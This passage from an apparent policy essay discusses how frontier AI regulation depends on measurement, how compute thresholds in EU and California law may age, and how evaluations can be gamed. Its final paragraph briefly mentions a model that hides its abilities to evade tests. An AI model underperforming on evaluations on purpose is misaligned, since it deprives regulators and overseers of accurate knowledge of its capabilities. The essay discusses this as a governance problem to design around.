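Agreeing on measurements may be the most urgent preparation, since every trigger depends on them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the evaluations and audits in a federal framework proposed by OpenAI rely on methods that "do not yet exist". A legislature can order an audit before anyone knows how to do one, but the result will depend on the method the auditor chooses.

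### Rules that age and rules that people game

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules and that mandatory transparency should come first. The history of the Delaney clause supports the concern that rules become outdated. As chemists learned to detect ever smaller traces, a rule written for significant ingredients began to apply to minute pesticide residues in processed food. In 1992 a court held that regulators could not ignore even negligible risks from these residues, and in 1996 Congress removed pesticides from the clause.

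The training thresholds in AI laws could become too high as training becomes more efficient. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. With more efficient training, a company can build an equally capable model while staying below either threshold. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself, whereas California's legislature would have to amend the law.

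A rule that is easy to update is also easy to weaken. One compromise is to fix the duty to act in statute, let experts revise the test that triggers it, and keep the old test in force until a new one is ready. The ozone treaty did something similar by letting its members vote to tighten limits.

Gaming is harder to prevent because both the company and the model may be able to do it. A company could train a model on published test questions or postpone a test it expects to fail. Secret tests, chosen by someone other than the developer and run at fixed stages of training, would make this harder, but they would be less effective against a model that hides its abilities. A trigger for stopping a model is therefore more reliable than a trigger for releasing it.
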